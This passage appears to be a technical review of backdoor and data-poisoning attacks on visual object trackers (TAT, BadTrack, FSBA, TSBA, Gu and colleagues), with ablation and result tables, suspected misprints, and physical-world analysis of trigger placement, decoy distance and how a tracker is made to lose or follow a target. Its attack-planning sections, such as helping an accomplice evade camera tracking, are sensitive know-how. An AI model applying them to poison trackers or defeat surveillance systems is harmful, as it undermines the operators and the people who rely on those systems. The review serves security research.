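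This is probably because Siamese trackers normally work by matching the template, so they should be somewhat attracted to a pattern beside the target if a related one appears in the template. STARK shows almost no such attraction, perhaps because its trigger was fainter. On this interpretation, TAT strengthens a tendency the Siamese trackers already have. It adds about 80 percentage points to their hit rates on OTB100.

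SiamRPN++ resisted the attack best on every benchmark. Cheng suggests that this is because it merges three predictions, each made from features at a different depth of the network, much like a small ensemble. No experiment in the thesis isolates this cause.

The backdoor barely affects tracking on clean video, where AUC falls by at most 1.8 points and often by less than 1. The loss is larger when the template contains a trigger but the search region does not. SiamFC++'s AUC on OTB100 then falls from 66.2% to 58.9%, although SiamRPN++ and STARK stay above 61%. An operator might detect that difference by comparing long recordings, but it would be hard to notice in a single video.

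This test always places the trigger 40 pixels from the centre of the search region, whereas a real decoy can be farther away, pass behind something or leave the region. Cheng found that hits become rarer with distance, and filmed a few attacks that succeeded with a printed trigger.

The meaning of the hit rate also depends on where the search region goes after the first hit, which the thesis does not specify. If the region follows the captured box, the real target soon falls outside it, and the tracker then only has to pick the trigger over the background. The same hit rate would be more impressive if the region returned to the target in every frame, because the tracker would have to pick the trigger over the target each time.

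### What each part of the method does

Cheng also trained SiamRPN++ with one component missing at a time and tested each version on OTB100. In the version without double triggers, the attacker put a trigger only in the search region of the poisoned samples. All figures are percentages.

| Version | AUC on clean video | AUC against true target, trigger in template only | AUC against trigger, both triggers present | Hits on trigger, both triggers present |
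|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.6 | 61.4 | 75.8 | 97.8 |
| No double triggers | 64.1 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| No contrastive loss | 63.7 | 62.5 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| No single trigger regularisation | 63.7 | 38.0 | 78.6 | 99.9 |

Without double triggers, the attack fails and hits fall to the chance level. According to Cheng, this happens because the tracker's output depends on the similarity between the two pictures. The tracker has not learned to look for a trigger that never appeared in a training template.

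The attack fails just as completely without the contrastive loss, even with both triggers and the false peak still in place. Cheng attributes this to the faintness of the trigger. At μ = 0.2, the two patches apparently have too little in common for the false labels alone to teach the tracker to match them. The thesis doesn't repeat the test with a bold trigger, so the result shows only that this faint trigger needs the contrastive loss.

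Both failed versions hit the trigger less often than a cleanly trained SiamRPN++, whose rate was 15.4%. Single trigger regularisation may explain this. Its samples reward the tracker for following the real target even though the template contains a trigger, which would weaken the natural attraction between the two patches. The result is also evidence against the idea that the 15.4% arises mainly because the trigger is sometimes so close to the target that a correct box counts as a hit. If it did, these versions should score about as high, since they track well on clean video.

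The last row shows that single trigger regularisation removes most of the unwanted effect of a trigger in the template alone, but slightly weakens the redirection. Leaving it out raises hits from 97.8% to 99.9%, but a trigger in the template alone then cuts the AUC against the true target from 63.7% to 38.0%. Without the regularisation, the tracker in effect has two backdoors. One redirects it when both triggers are present, and the other often makes it lose its target when only the template has a trigger.

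These ablations cover one tracker on one benchmark. STARK combines the template and the search region differently, so it might depend less or more on any of the three components.

### Does the backdoor control the size of the box as well as its position?

The poisoned loss contains only the classification branch, and the pseudocode leaves both kinds of poisoned sample out of the box-regression loss. The formula for single trigger regularisation, however, includes the true box. Under either description, no sample trains the regression branch to fit the size of a box around the trigger, so the attack probably controls the box's position more tightly than its size.

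The OTB100 results for SiamFC++ seem at first to confirm this. The centre of its box is near the trigger in 99.8% of frames, but the average IoU is only 0.56. A perfectly centred box would have that IoU if it were 48 pixels wide and high instead of 64.

But the IoU of 0.56 could also come from a box that is the same size as the 64-pixel trigger but shifted 18 pixels to one side. If the image is at the same scale as the search region, that box still counts as a hit under the 20-pixel rule. The thesis does not report the width and height of the predicted boxes, which would show which explanation is correct.

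Normal tracking isn't perfect either, so the box's fit around the trigger should be compared with its fit around a real target. Dividing the AUC by the precision gives a rough average IoU for the frames where the box is roughly in the right place, assuming the other frames add almost nothing to the AUC. Cheng's results for the backdoored trackers give the following values.

| Tracker | OTB100, real target | OTB100, trigger | UAV123, real target | UAV123, trigger |
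|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| SiamFC++ | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| STARK | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

SiamRPN++ fits its box around the trigger about as well as around a real target, and STARK fits it much better. Only SiamFC++ does worse, and whether it does depends on the benchmark. Its AUC against the trigger is 78.3% on LaSOT and 89.1% on GOT-10k. Its training data included videos from those two benchmarks but none from OTB100 or UAV123, which may help explain why its results vary.

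The claim that TAT controls position better than size is plausible for SiamFC++ on two benchmarks but unsupported for the other trackers, so it doesn't hold in general.

The box can fit the trigger well without false boxes because the regression branch still learns from the clean samples to find the edges of whatever is at the chosen position, and the trigger is a square patch with clear edges. The search region is scaled to the target, so a square target in it measures about 64 pixels, the same as the trigger. For such a target, a box that moved to the trigger without changing its size would already fit quite well.

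If the target's shape differs from the trigger's, the tracker has to reshape its box to fit the trigger. A pedestrian whose box is 60 × 120 pixels in the original frame measures about 43 × 86 pixels in the resized search region. If that box moved to the trigger unchanged, the IoU would be only about 0.55. STARK's average of about 0.9 on all four benchmarks suggests that it does fit its box to the trigger. But the thesis lists detailed training settings only for the two Siamese trackers, so it is uncertain whether STARK learned this without false box labels.

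The attacker can't control the box's size separately from the trigger's. The trigger was 64 by 64 pixels in every test, and the intended box was always the trigger's outline. An attacker who wanted a box twice as large as the trigger would need a different training signal.

### What the comparison with other attacks measures

Cheng also compares TAT with five earlier attacks on SiamRPN++, using OTB100. One is FSBA, the few-shot backdoor attack, and the other four are adversarial attacks such as CSA, which is meant to shrink the predicted box. The table gives the drop in percentage points.

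| Attack | Drop in AUC | Drop in precision |
|---|---|---|
| SPARK | not given | 29.8 |
| EAA | not given | 40.8 |
| CSA | 37.2 | 44.3 |
| OSAA | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| FSBA | 55.4 | 74.6 |
| TAT | 56.6 | 75.3 |

TAT has the largest drop in both columns. Cheng concludes that it is the most destructive attack, even though it adds triggers to only the first 10% of each video's frames, while SPARK and CSA alter every frame. But these figures measure distance from the true target, so they are evidence only that the tracker loses the target.

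Li and colleagues tested the few-shot attack (FSBA) on SiamRPN++ with triggers in the first 10% of frames. The cleanly trained tracker had a precision of 83.81% and an AUC of 62.15%, while the backdoored one had a precision of 9.17% and an AUC of 6.79%. The differences, 74.64 and 55.36 points, match the figures in the FSBA row of the comparison, even though FSBA has no intended box.

The 10% limit leads to the same conclusion for TAT. Precision is a share of frames, so frames with triggers can account for at most 10 of the 75.3 points. The other 65 or more must come from frames without a trigger, where the tracker has no decoy to follow. Presumably the trigger pulls the box off the target early on and the tracker never recovers. The tracker follows the trigger for at most a tenth of the video, and after that it has simply lost its target.

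TAT's 0.7-point lead over FSBA is also too small to mean much. The two attacks started from different clean trackers, and the thesis doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. If TAT started from Cheng's own cleanly trained SiamRPN++, which had a precision of 85.7%, then 10.4% remained after the attack, compared with 9.2% after FSBA. By that measure, FSBA did slightly more damage with a much smaller trigger.

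TAT has a clearer advantage on clean video. It costs SiamRPN++ half a point of AUC on OTB100, against 7.5 points for FSBA.

A comparison of redirection would need other attacks that also aim at a chosen box, scored against that box. The obvious candidate, *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*, is missing from the table. The table below sets the average IoU with the intended box that its patterns achieved on an untampered SiamFC++ beside TAT's results for the same type of tracker:

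| Benchmark | Universal patterns, no backdoor | TAT |
|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 0.759 | 0.561 |
| LaSOT | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| GOT-10k | 0.840 | 0.891 |

The backdoor does better on two benchmarks and worse on the third, so it has no consistent advantage in accuracy over an attack that does not tamper with the tracker's training. Small differences in the scores are not informative, because the experiments differ in patch size, patch placement and how the trackers were trained.

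## Redirection through poisoned data alone: position, path and box size

TAT requires the attacker to run the training. A poison-only attacker supplies just frames and boxes, which the victim's own program turns into labels. BadTrack showed in 2023 that such an attacker can make a tracker lose its target. Gu and colleagues showed in 2025 that the attacker can sometimes also send the box to a chosen place, although success depends heavily on the tracker and on which frames the attacker alters.

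### How BadTrack teaches a tracker to avoid a pattern

Huang and colleagues paste a small chessboard pattern into 10% of the training frames. Each side of the pattern is 15% of √(wh), or about 13 pixels for the 60 × 120 pedestrian. The pattern's position matters more than it would in an attack on an image classifier, because the training program crops each frame before passing it to the network. The crop leaves out a pattern that is too far from the target, while a pattern on the target becomes part of the positive examples. If the pattern is between these areas, in the part of the search region outside the template, the program treats every candidate box containing it as a negative example.

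BadTrack uses four spots in that area (above, below, left and right of the target), each halfway between the edges of the template and the search region. For the pedestrian, the spots are 133 pixels from the centre. The attacker doesn't need to know which tracker the victim will train. A Siamese tracker cuts a 177-pixel template and a 355-pixel search region for this pedestrian, and OSTrack's are 170 and 339 pixels, so the same spots lie in the background for both.

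The clean-label version puts the pattern in one of these spots and leaves the box on the target. The dirty-label version puts the pattern in the centre of the target and moves the box to one of the spots. In both versions, the pattern is outside the box and counts as background.

The tests used a clean template and placed the pattern on the target in every later frame. The AUC on LaSOT, in percent, was as follows.

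| Tracker | Training data | AUC, no trigger | AUC, trigger on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Clean | 47.9 | 44.8 |
| SiamRPN++ | Dirty-label | 46.9 | 7.2 |
| SiamRPN++ | Clean-label | 49.3 | 19.5 |
| OSTrack | Clean | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| OSTrack | Dirty-label | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| OSTrack | Clean-label | 68.9 | 17.5 |

On SiamRPN++, the dirty-label version made the tracker lose its target nearly as effectively as the few-shot attack FSBA, which requires control of the training. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, FSBA leaves an AUC of 5.6% with the trigger, but it also reduces the AUC on clean video from 48.8% to 38.4%, which makes it easier to notice than the data-poisoning attack.

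The pattern's design also matters. With clean-label poisoning, SiamRPN++ kept an AUC of 28% when the pattern was a plain white square, but only 9% when it was a patch of random colours. Poisoning more than about 20% of the frames began to harm tracking on clean video.

### Why moved boxes failed on OSTrack

Moved boxes had no visible effect on OSTrack, so false boxes may also fail to redirect other transformer trackers. Huang and colleagues think OSTrack is robust to labelling errors because it learns from patches of the entire search region. By their account, a wrong label on a candidate box has more influence on SiamRPN++ because it evaluates each candidate from local features.

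Their attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence OSTrack's output, fit this account. After dirty-label poisoning, attention stayed on the target even with the pattern on it, whereas after clean-label poisoning the pattern drew attention away. But the maps mainly confirm that the dirty-label backdoor failed and don't establish why. OSTrack also trained for 300 epochs and SiamRPN++ for 20, on partly different datasets, so the two differ in more than architecture.

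The false boxes may also have been hard to learn from. BadTrack moves a box in one of four directions onto an arbitrary piece of background, so the poisoned samples share no feature from which the network could learn where to put the box. A redirection attack can put something recognisable inside the moved box. In Cheng's experiments, STARK, which also has transformer layers, followed the trigger almost perfectly, although Cheng controlled the training. OSTrack's resistance to BadTrack's false boxes is therefore weak evidence that it would resist redirection.

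Updating the model during the video may offer better protection. DiMP does this, and even with clean-label BadTrack, the trigger lowered its AUC on LaSOT only from 54.4% to 49.6%. Huang and colleagues note that DiMP also takes several frames as input and doesn't divide them into the template and larger search region that BadTrack relies on to choose where to place the trigger.

### Where the box goes when a tracker avoids the pattern

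BadTrack has no intended box, but its errors are not random. Huang and colleagues sorted OSTrack's behaviour on LaSOT videos into several types. Usually the box left the target at once. In a racing clip, it went to another object that looked like the target. In a surfing clip with no lookalike nearby, it covered only the half of the surfboard without the pattern. In a clip of a kite against an almost empty background, the attack failed and the box stayed on the kite. In a clip of a crab, the box stayed on the target while the background was plain and jumped to another object as soon as one appeared.

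All of this makes sense if the backdoor lowers the target's score and doesn't change any other scores. The tracker then picks the best remaining match, which is a lookalike if there is one. Against a plain background, the target may still score highest.

These jumps to lookalikes are not redirection, because nobody chose the lookalike in advance. An attacker might still exploit them by putting the trigger on the target and sending a similar-looking person or vehicle alongside it. The trigger would then push the box away from the target, whereas TAT's trigger pulls the box towards itself. Huang and colleagues did not test this; they scored BadTrack only against the true target.

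### Teaching a tracker to follow the pattern

Gu and colleagues use the same labelling rule to make the pattern attract the tracker. The pattern's position inside or outside the annotated box determines its effect.

| What the tracker learns | Clean-label (box stays correct) | Dirty-label (box moved) |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid the pattern, as in BadTrack | Pattern beside the target | Pattern on the target, box moved off it |
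| To follow the pattern, as in the 2025 attack | Pattern on the target | Pattern elsewhere, box moved onto it |

Suppose a dirty-label attacker pastes the pattern 100 pixels to the right of the pedestrian and moves the box there. As in the lamp post example, training then rewards the tracker for choosing the pattern over the pedestrian. The result is much like TAT's false peak, except that the victim's program produces it. Unlike in TAT, the regression branch also receives a false example.

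In the clean-label version, the pattern lies on top of the pedestrian and the box is correct. The tracker learns the pattern as part of the target's appearance. If the pattern later appears elsewhere, that location may score highly enough for the tracker to move the box there.

The attacker also faces a trade-off. BadTrack's clean-label pattern lies outside the annotated box, but a pattern meant to attract the box has to sit inside it, where, according to Huang and colleagues, inspectors look most.

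### Scattered frames and whole videos

An attacker can alter random frames from many videos or every frame of selected videos. Gu and colleagues tried both and call them random frame poisoning and random video poisoning. The choice matters because the training program draws its template and search region from two frames of the same video.

For example, if an attacker poisons frames at random at BadTrack's rate of 10%, both frames carry the pattern in only 1% of pairs, and exactly one does in 18%. If the attacker instead poisons every frame in 10% of the videos, both frames carry the pattern in 10% of pairs, and no pair has it in only one frame.

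Scattered frames should therefore suit dirty-label poisoning much better than clean-label poisoning. In a typical useful pair, the template shows the pedestrian without the pattern. Dirty-label poisoning moves the search region's box onto the pattern, so the network has to learn to go to the pattern instead of matching the template. Clean-label poisoning keeps the box on the pedestrian, so the network can match the pedestrian as usual and largely ignore the pattern on top.

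The clean-label attacker has a better chance when whole videos are poisoned, because the pattern is then on the target in both pictures. Matching the pattern gives the right answer every time, and it is easier than matching a pedestrian who turns around or walks into shadow. Training then resembles TAT's double trigger poisoning, without any change to the loss.

The results mostly agree with this reasoning. Clean-label poisoning of scattered frames is usually the weakest of the four combinations and sometimes has no effect.

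### Changing the size of the box

Gu and colleagues tested size attacks on SiamFC++ and SiamRPN++ at five settings from 0.90 to 1.10. The setting is presumably the factor by which the attacker tries to change the box. They report the outcome as "SR", which seems to be the size of the predicted box divided by the size of the true one. In tracking, "SR" often stands for success rate, but a success rate can't exceed 1, and some of these values are above 2. The values are close to 1 for cleanly trained trackers. For attacked trackers, they are mostly smaller at settings below 1 and larger at settings above 1. On this interpretation, the size ratios at the two extreme settings were as follows.

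| Benchmark and tracker | Setting | Clean training | Dirty-label, scattered frames | Clean-label, scattered frames | Dirty-label, whole videos | Clean-label, whole videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOT-10k, SiamFC++ | 0.90 | 1.051 | 0.743 | 1.002 | 0.732 | 0.728 |
| GOT-10k, SiamFC++ | 1.10 | 1.071 | 1.544 | 1.351 | 1.781 | 1.733 |
| GOT-10k, SiamRPN++ | 0.90 | 0.979 | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.743 |
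| GOT-10k, SiamRPN++ | 1.10 | 0.120 (probably 1.120) | 1.526 | 1.456 | 1.479 | 1.657 |
| OTB100, SiamFC++ | 0.90 | 1.128 | 1.736 (probably 0.736) | 1.064 | 0.718 | 0.726 |
| OTB100, SiamFC++ | 1.10 | 1.106 | 1.734 | 2.049 (doubtful) | 2.049 | 1.957 |
| OTB100, SiamRPN++ | 0.90 | 0.994 | 0.864 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| OTB100, SiamRPN++ | 1.10 | 1.105 | 1.338 | 1.322 | 1.291 | 1.502 |

Two of the published values are almost certainly misprints. One is the box ratio of 0.120 for a clean SiamRPN++, whose ratio at the neighbouring setting of 1.05 is 1.114. The other is the ratio of 1.736 for an attack that is meant to shrink the box and does so at 0.95, where the ratio is 0.848.

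The doubtful 2.049 for clean-label poisoning of scattered frames on OTB100 is identical to the value for dirty-label poisoning of whole videos. The two attacks also share the value 1.544 at the setting 1.05. Clean-label poisoning of scattered frames is the weakest attack at both settings on GOT-10k, so its tie for first place on OTB100 looks like a copying error.

SiamFC++ is more vulnerable than SiamRPN++. Three of the four attacks shrink its box to about 0.73 of the true size on both benchmarks, if the 1.736 is corrected, while the fourth, clean-label poisoning of scattered frames, barely changes the ratio. Attacks that aim for a smaller box affect SiamRPN++ about as strongly on GOT-10k, but on OTB100 its ratio falls only from 0.994 to about 0.86.

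At a setting of 1.00, the backdoored trackers have ratios between 1.04 and 1.13, the same range as the clean trackers. The backdoor therefore doesn't distort the box size unless the attacker chooses to change it.

### Where the instruction to shrink or grow comes from

A clean-label sample has a correct box, so the factor 0.90 must be in the image rather than the label. The most natural explanation is that training teaches the tracker to treat the pattern as the target, and that the attacker controls the box at test time by changing the pattern's size or position.

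The results for clean trackers support this. SiamRPN++ trained on clean data has a ratio of 0.994 on OTB100 at the 0.90 setting and 1.105 at the 1.10 setting. This tracker has no backdoor, so its results should change with the setting only if the test videos change too.

If this is right, the size attack is a decoy attack in which the decoy's appearance determines the box. An attacker could then use one poisoned dataset to produce either a small or a large box, without retraining the tracker for each. A dirty-label attacker could also write a wrong width and height directly into the annotations.

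### How small changes of size build up

The measured ratios are further from 1 than the settings. Boxes 1.10 times the true size would give a ratio of 1.10, or 1.21 if the ratio compares areas. For SiamFC++, the ratio reaches 1.78 on GOT-10k and 2.05 on OTB100.

Re-cropping could produce the difference because size changes compound from frame to frame. If each box is r times as large as the previous one, the box is rⁿ times its original size after n frames. With r = 1.10, it doubles in a little over seven frames.

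The growth can't continue for long, since 100 such frames would make the box almost 14,000 times as wide. The edges of the frame would stop it well before that, and the network presumably still reacts to the visible edges of the target or the pattern. The test may also have covered only short stretches of video. The table compares the results for SiamFC++ after dirty-label poisoning of whole videos with the average ratio that unlimited compounding would give over the first ten frames.

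| Setting | Single change of width | Average over ten compounding frames | Measured on GOT-10k | Measured on OTB100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 2.05 |

Ten frames is an arbitrary length, so the close match at 1.10 on GOT-10k is partly luck. Even so, size changes seem to accumulate over several frames and then level off, and shrinking levels off sooner than growth. This is possibly because a small box produces a small search region, where the real target fills much of the picture and its edges pull the predicted box outwards again. Clean SiamFC++ boxes are also already 5% to 13% too large, which accounts for some of the excess at the upper settings.

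### Moving the box along a path

For attacks on position, Gu and colleagues report a "slope" at a setting called "fix" and at four values of a parameter β. The slope is probably how far the box moves per frame relative to its own size, since it is close to β when the attack works and close to 0 when the box is meant to stand still. The results on OTB100 were as follows.

| Tracker and training data | Hold still | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
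|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC++, clean | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| SiamFC++, dirty-label, scattered frames | 0.006 | 0.099 | 0.185 | 0.255 | 0.318 |
| SiamFC++, clean-label, scattered frames | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.111 | 0.133 | 0.153 |
| SiamFC++, dirty-label, whole videos | 0.006 | 0.091 | 0.181 | 0.257 | 0.324 |
| SiamFC++, clean-label, whole videos | 0.007 | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.260 | 0.326 |
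| SiamRPN++, clean | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| SiamRPN++, dirty-label, scattered frames | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.161 | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| SiamRPN++, clean-label, scattered frames | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| SiamRPN++, dirty-label, whole videos | 0.008 | 0.078 | 0.171 | 0.235 | 0.288 |
| SiamRPN++, clean-label, whole videos | 0.011 | 0.070 | 0.145 | 0.187 | 0.216 |

The clean trackers' slope of about 0.03 presumably reflects the target's own motion. When the attacker wants the box to stay still, three of the attacks on SiamFC++ reduce the slope to about a fifth of that, so the box nearly stops while the target keeps moving.

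When the attacker wants the box to move, it moves faster as β rises. Under the same three attacks, SiamFC++ reaches 91% to 99% of the requested speed at β = 0.1 and about 80% at β = 0.4.

These shifts add up because the tracker re-crops each frame around its last predicted position. For a 40-pixel target, β = 0.1 moves the prediction 4 pixels per frame. If the target stands still, its centre leaves the 160-pixel search region after 20 frames. At β = 0.4, the shift is 16 pixels per frame and this takes five frames, or a little over six at the speed SiamFC++ actually reached. Removing the pattern after that is unlikely to bring the tracker back to the target.

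The box may fall short at higher speeds because the cosine window penalises larger shifts from the centre of the search region more heavily. The frame's edge may also lower the average speed. A box that starts in the middle of a 640-pixel-wide frame and moves 16 pixels per frame reaches the side after 20 frames, and the average drops if the measurement continues after that.

Clean-label poisoning of scattered frames fails to steer SiamRPN++. The pattern disturbs the tracker slightly, but the slope stays at about 0.05 whether the attacker aims for 0.2 or 0.4.

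The corresponding results for SiamRPN++ on GOT-10k are unreliable because the published rows for scattered frames are identical to those for whole videos at all five settings, for both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. Separate training runs would not agree to three decimal places in ten pairs. The printed slope for clean-label poisoning of scattered frames is 0.077 at β = 0.1. When Gu and colleagues combined shrinking with movement on the same tracker and benchmark, this kind of poisoning gave a slope of 0.040, the same as clean training. The 0.077 therefore probably belongs only to whole videos, and the attack on scattered frames was probably much weaker.

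### Controlling position and size together

The combined attacks provide the best evidence of redirection because Gu and colleagues also report an average IoU for them. They apparently measured this IoU against the intended box, since the clean trackers score low. A clean SiamFC++, for example, scores at most 0.398 here, but its IoU with the true boxes of OTB100 is about 0.65. The IoUs on OTB100 were as follows.

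| Tracker and aim | Clean training | Dirty-label, scattered frames | Clean-label, scattered frames | Dirty-label, whole videos | Clean-label, whole videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC++, shrink and hold still | 0.277 | 0.504 | 0.412 | 0.524 | 0.535 |
| SiamFC++, shrink and move | 0.117 | 0.494 | 0.251 | 0.497 | 0.501 |
| SiamFC++, expand and hold still | 0.398 | 0.712 | 0.701 | 0.853 | 0.824 |
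| SiamFC++, expand and move | 0.324 | 0.675 | 0.600 | 0.803 | 0.779 |
| SiamRPN++, shrink and hold still | 0.283 | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.379 | 0.362 |
| SiamRPN++, shrink and move | 0.109 | 0.290 | 0.118 | 0.289 | 0.235 |
| SiamRPN++, expand and hold still | 0.376 | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.529 |
| SiamRPN++, expand and move | 0.300 | 0.393 | 0.363 | 0.376 | 0.430 |

Poisoning whole videos clearly redirects SiamFC++ to a large, stationary box. The backdoored tracker reaches an IoU of 0.853 with the intended box, compared with 0.398 for the clean tracker. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* achieved a lower IoU, 0.759, on the same tracker and benchmark without a backdoor, but the intended boxes differ, and a large box is an easier target.

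Box size explains part of the gap between the shrinking and expanding attacks. A predicted box of the right size that is 5 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 0.88 if it is 80 pixels wide, but only 0.70 if it is 28 pixels wide. An average IoU of about 0.5 for a shrunken box can therefore come from fairly small pixel errors, or from a box that matches almost perfectly in half of the frames and misses completely in the rest. The average doesn't show which of these happened, although the consequences would be very different for someone relying on the tracker.

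SiamRPN++ is much harder to redirect. The best attack on it reaches an IoU of 0.529 on OTB100, and the attacks that shrink and move its box don't exceed 0.290. Clean-label poisoning of scattered frames scores 0.118, compared with 0.109 for clean training, so it doesn't redirect the tracker. The size ratio and slope in that test (1.023 and 0.033) also nearly match the clean tracker's (1.041 and 0.033). Attacks do better on GOT-10k, with a maximum of 0.623 for SiamRPN++ and 0.763 for SiamFC++.

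When entire videos are poisoned, keeping the boxes correct barely weakens the attack on SiamFC++, where the clean-label IoU is within 0.03 of the dirty-label IoU for all four aims. On SiamRPN++, clean-label poisoning of whole videos is the strongest attack when the box has to grow, but it is weaker than dirty-label poisoning when the box has to shrink and move. Moving the boxes therefore helps mainly when the poisoned frames are scattered.

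The two kinds of accumulation can interfere with each other. Suppose a 40-pixel box becomes 10% narrower in each frame and always moves a tenth of its current width. It moves 4 pixels, then 3.6, then 3.24, and never travels more than 40 pixels in total. A growing box would move farther in each frame. For SiamFC++ on OTB100, however, every attack except clean-label poisoning of scattered frames has a slope between 0.090 and 0.098, whether the box shrinks or grows. Either Gu and colleagues measured the slope relative to the current box, or the steps don't depend on the box's changing size.

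### Triggers on both the target and the background

In *TSBA* (*Pattern Recognition*, March 2026), the attacker combines the two placements, attaching triggers in two stages to the target and to a selected part of the background. The attacker also optimises the triggers with two losses. A contrastive loss is meant to make them more effective, and a total variation loss makes them smoother and less conspicuous by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

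Knowing where the triggers are placed isn't enough to predict where the box will go. If the training boxes are correct, a trigger on the target teaches the tracker to follow the pattern, while one in the background teaches it to avoid the pattern. Combining the two could cause redirection or target loss, depending on what each of the two stages does and whether both use the same trigger.

TSBA's abstract criticises some earlier attacks for being untargeted, which suggests that redirection was a goal, but it reports no score against an intended box. TSBA is therefore evidence only that poisoned data can disrupt tracking. It goes further than BadTrack in this respect because it also works on trackers that use temporal information, whereas BadTrack had little effect on DiMP.

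Redirection through poisoned data alone has been measured only on SiamFC++ and SiamRPN++, two Siamese trackers from 2019. No comparable test appears to exist for OSTrack or for any tracker released in 2025 or 2026. Clean-label poisoning of whole videos would be the obvious attack to try on these trackers, since OSTrack resisted BadTrack's moved boxes but not its correctly labelled samples.

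## Where the trigger must appear, and what happens in front of a camera

In Cheng's benchmark tests, a program pastes the trigger into every frame at a chosen distance from the centre of the search region. An attacker in the street must instead get the trigger into the images the tracker uses, at the right moment and at a size that works. The known attacks differ widely in how hard this is.

### Which pictures need the trigger

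TAT needs the trigger in the template when tracking starts and again in the search region when the box is supposed to move. With a trigger in the template alone, the tracker keeps following its target, though sometimes less accurately. On LaSOT, the backdoored SiamFC++'s AUC falls from 53.0% to 47.3%, while STARK's hardly changes (58.5% to 58.0%). Cheng reports no test with a clean template and a trigger only in the scene. TAT's poisoned training samples don't include that combination, so the tracker isn't trained to respond to it.

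An attacker who wants to help an accomplice escape tracking can easily get a trigger into the template, because the accomplice can wear the pattern from the start. Moving the box off a stranger is much harder, because the attacker would have to put the pattern on or beside the stranger before tracking begins, or tamper with the tracker's input.

The poison-only attack by Gu and colleagues may avoid this difficulty. They write that the pattern's presence alone can activate the backdoor. If so, an attacker could walk up with the pattern to a target that a camera is already following.

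Redirection with a trigger only in the search region is most plausible when the attacker has poisoned scattered frames and moved their boxes. Some training pairs then combine a clean template with a marked search region, the same combination the tracker would receive in the street. Poisoning whole videos never produces such pairs, so if its good redirection scores depend on a marked template, they would be less useful to an attacker.

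| Attack | Template | Later frames | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT | Trigger needed | Trigger on the decoy | Box goes to the decoy |
| Gu and colleagues | Can probably be clean | Pattern in the search region | Box follows the pattern |
| FSBA | Trigger on the target | No trigger needed | Tracker loses its target |
| BadTrack | Clean | Trigger on the target | Tracker loses its target |

FSBA can behave a little like TAT when its trigger is in both pictures. Li and colleagues mapped which parts of the search region most influenced a backdoored SiamFC++ that was tracking a basketball player. The tracker's attention moved away from the player when only one picture contained a trigger, and concentrated on the trigger when both did. FSBA's training doesn't reward this concentration, so Siamese trackers probably match two copies of a pattern readily. However, the maps don't show where the tracker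 placed its box.

### How close the decoy must be

The tracker cannot respond to a trigger outside the search region. For the 60 × 120 pedestrian, the region reaches about 178 pixels from the centre in each direction. If the pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall, that is about 2.5 metres on either side. The region scales with the box, so the distance in metres stays the same however far the pedestrian is from the camera. The 2.5 metres applies only to a decoy at the same distance from the camera as the pedestrian. A decoy closer to the camera can be many metres from the pedestrian and still appear next to them in the picture.

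Inside the search region, the cosine window gives more weight to positions near the centre. Cheng measured the effect on OTB100 by pasting the trigger at five distances from the centre of SiamRPN++'s search region, and then at random positions with the window switched off. The table also gives the equivalent distance for the example pedestrian and the raw-score lead the trigger needs over a target at the centre.

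| Distance in the search region | Distance for the pedestrian | Window value | Lead needed | Hits on trigger (%) | AUC against trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 0.8 m | 0.728 | 0.20 | 97.8 | 75.8 |
| 50 pixels | 1.0 m | 0.562 | 0.32 | 89.6 | 68.3 |
| 60 pixels | 1.2 m | 0.396 | 0.44 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| 70 pixels | 1.4 m | 0.137 | 0.62 | 54.3 | 37.0 |
| 80 pixels | 1.6 m | 0.062 | 0.68 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
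| Random, window off | varies | 1 | 0 | 98.8 | 74.8 |

The last row is strong evidence that the window causes the decline. Without the window, the tracker picks the trigger almost everywhere in the region, so the network can usually recognise a distant trigger. The hit rate also falls most between 60 and 70 pixels, where the window value drops most steeply.

If the real target was at the centre throughout, the table also shows that the trigger's raw score was higher than the target's by more than 0.20 in about 98% of frames and by more than 0.68, a very large margin, in about 40%.

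The result at 40 pixels may overstate how well the attack works, though. A square target and the trigger are each about 64 pixels wide in the resized search region. If their centres are 40 pixels apart horizontally, the trigger hides three eighths of the target. Cheng says that the trigger must not cover the target, but at this distance that is possible only if the target is at most 16 pixels wide. A trigger directly beside a square target avoids covering it only when their centres are at least 64 pixels apart. At 64 pixels, the hit rate is probably between 54% and 74%.

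A hit rate of 40% per frame could still be enough for an attacker with a real decoy, because the box needs to jump to the decoy only once if it then stays there.

### Why the target is hard to get back

After the capture, the cosine window favours the decoy. If the real target is 80 pixels away, it now needs a lead of 0.68 to win the tracker back, the same lead the decoy needed to capture it from that distance.

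The target may also leave the search region. Suppose the trigger is 89 pixels wide in the original frame, or 64 pixels in the pedestrian's search region. A box that fits this trigger produces a search region about 357 pixels across, nearly the same as before. If the pedestrian stands still while someone starts 0.8 metres from them and carries the decoy away at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian's centre leaves the region after about 1.2 seconds. Carrying the decoy away from the camera also helps the attacker, because the box and the search region shrink as the decoy looks smaller. When the trigger looks half as wide, the region reaches only about 90 pixels to each side.

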